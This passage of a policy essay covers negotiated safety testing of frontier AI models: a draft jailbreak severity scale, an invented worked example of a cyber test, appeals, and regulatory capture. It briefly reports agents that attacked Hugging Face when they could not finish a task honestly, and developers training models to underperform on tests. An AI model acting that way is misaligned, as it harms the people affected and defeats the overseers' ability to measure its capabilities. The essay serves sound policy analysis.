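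The public should at least learn which version the testers examined, how much effort they made, what the threshold was and whether the model met it. Working exploits and unused questions can stay confidential. The evaluator can also refuse a job that allows too little time or access to support the conclusion its client wants, as Apollo Research in effect did with Claude Opus 4.6. It could also insist on approving any summary that carries its name, which would have helped AISI when Anthropic described its Fable 5 jailbreak so mildly.

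### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A pass-or-fail threshold is too crude for jailbreaks, because every leading model can be jailbroken. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

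The draft from Anthropic rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

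The scores add up to a provisional level. Raters can raise that level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same, Amazon's report would apparently rate CJS-0. But the scale is supposed to rate the technique, and nobody has published a test of the technique on harder code. Officials who suspected it could do more would still have disagreed with Anthropic about the first score, although they would have known which experiment to ask for.

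Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools creates another difficulty. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have rated highly, but the same output would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That is sensible for an old flaw, but it creates a problem when two companies' models can both be jailbroken to do the same new kind of attack. Each company could say its jailbreak adds nothing because attackers can use the other model, even though fixing both would take the ability away from attackers. An authority should therefore score such jailbreaks together.

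*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the draft's publication on 3 July. Anthropic still calls it an early draft and doesn't seem to have published a finished version. The related reporting programme has made more progress. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme offers no payment and doesn't cover biology. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

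Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe problems, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids. Developers and governments would still have to agree on how severe a problem must be to justify restricting a model, and on who scores the severity.

### A cyber test with 20 disputed tasks

Suppose an authority drafts a cybersecurity test with 100 tasks. A model that solves at least 60% of them counts as too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The developer has already fixed the version it will submit, so it can read the tasks but can't train that version on them. It objects to 20 of the tasks, and an evaluator that neither side picked has to rule on those objections before anyone runs the model.

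To see what each change would do, the evaluator first runs the test on two older models. Experts have watched one of them break into well-defended networks, and they agree that the other adds almost nothing to an attacker's abilities. A good test should put the two far apart, with the dangerous one above the threshold. These are the (invented) results:

| Developer's objection | Tasks | Solved by dangerous model | Solved by harmless model | Ruling |
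|---|---|---|---|---|
| A setup error makes the task impossible | 5 | 0 | 0 | Remove |
| The task is a puzzle unrelated to real attacks | 4 | 3 | 3 | Remove |
| Any public model can already do it | 4 | 4 | 4 | Remove |
| The public version will refuse the request | 7 | 7 | 0 | Keep |
| None | 80 | 47 | 22 | Keep |

In the authority's draft, the dangerous model scores 61% and the harmless one 29%. After the evaluator removes 13 tasks, the dangerous model solves 54 of 87, or 62%, and the harmless one 22 of 87, or 25%. The gap has grown from 32 to 37 percentage points, so the developer's objections have improved the test.

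The seven tasks the evaluator kept are the ones that best separate the two models. The developer may be right that its public version would refuse them, but checking that would require a separate test of the safeguards. If the evaluator had removed all 20 tasks, the dangerous model would have solved 47 of 80, or 59%, and passed.

Some corrections work against the developer. Removing only the five impossible tasks would raise the dangerous model's score to 64%. A developer might still want them removed, because a model that can't finish a task honestly may look for another way, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Other corrections are sound but lower the dangerous model's score. Removing only the four easy tasks would widen the gap slightly but bring that score down to 59%, so the authority has to recheck the threshold whenever the tasks change.

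The developer also asks for a single attempt at each task. The evaluator should refuse unless a failed attempt would get a real attacker caught.

The same check also applies to the authority. If officials padded the draft with 20 tasks that any model can solve, the harmless model's score would rise from 29% to 41% and the gap would shrink to 27 points.

Two older models provide little evidence about a test, and a test that separates them well can still miss a new kind of attack. The evaluator would want several models of each kind, and should still require whoever proposes a change to justify it without relying on the scores. Otherwise the parties could end up choosing tasks that happen to fit the old models.

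### Appeals and courts

A developer that thinks the evaluator got the seven tasks wrong needs a way to appeal. Amarin's disputes with the FDA show that where an appeal should go depends on the complaint. Amarin took its scientific argument about ANCHOR to senior officials inside the agency. It took a legal argument, over whether Vascepa qualified for five years of market exclusivity, to a federal court, which set aside the FDA's decision in May 2015. Amarin's law firm, Covington (2015), describes the case as the first known successful challenge of its kind since 1984.

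Courts are good at deciding whether an agency followed the law and explained its decision, but judges have no special skill in choosing a token budget. Courts are also slow compared with AI development. The exclusivity ruling came almost three years after the FDA approved the drug, and in that time a leading AI model would be obsolete. Technical appeals should therefore go first to a few experts who did not write the test and who must answer within, say, ten days. The restriction could stay in force for those ten days, since the possible harm from a dangerous release is usually much greater than the harm from a short delay.

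Court review would still matter for restrictions that last longer or seem politically motivated. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It wants these protections to apply whichever law officials use. In June the Commerce Department used export controls, which a safeguard written only for AI testing would not have covered. The think tank calls two recent bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts at such rules.

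All of these appeals help a developer whose model has failed. When a dangerous model passes, only members of the public have an obvious reason to appeal, and they may not know about the test. The evaluator, or another agency with access to the results, should be able to challenge a pass on the same terms.

### Capture and evasion

Critics of negotiated testing fear that it will lead to capture, in which the authority gradually adopts the industry's point of view. The developer attends every negotiation, knows the most about the model and may later employ the officials it negotiates with. After enough reasonable concessions, the test may no longer detect any problems. The Boeing case makes this fear hard to dismiss.

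The FDA's record is only partly reassuring. It withdrew its agreement with Amarin after a successful trial, so the agreement did not force it to accept weak evidence. But such withdrawals are rare. The FDA attributes this to the care it takes before agreeing, while a sceptic could reply that an agency too close to the industry would also rarely withdraw an agreement.

Written objections and reasons would let outsiders look for a pattern in the changes an authority accepts. If nearly every change over two years makes the tests easier to pass, something is probably wrong. Developers mostly raise the objections that help them, so the changes will tilt somewhat toward easier tests unless the evaluator also looks for errors that make the tests too easy.

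The opposite worry is that developers may try to evade a test imposed without negotiation. A developer that regards a test as arbitrary may train its model to do badly on it, describe a new model as a minor update or give the testers as little help as the law allows. Minimal help is the hardest of these to detect, and if it lowers the model's score, the authority may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

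Negotiation can reduce the resentment, but the same amount of money would still be at stake. A developer that had agreed to a test would also know exactly which dangers the authority would not examine. So the authority could agree on most of the test and reserve part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for tasks it doesn't announce. A bad result on one of those tasks would not be enough to fail the model, but it would entitle the authority to run a second test for the same danger, under terms the two sides had already agreed.
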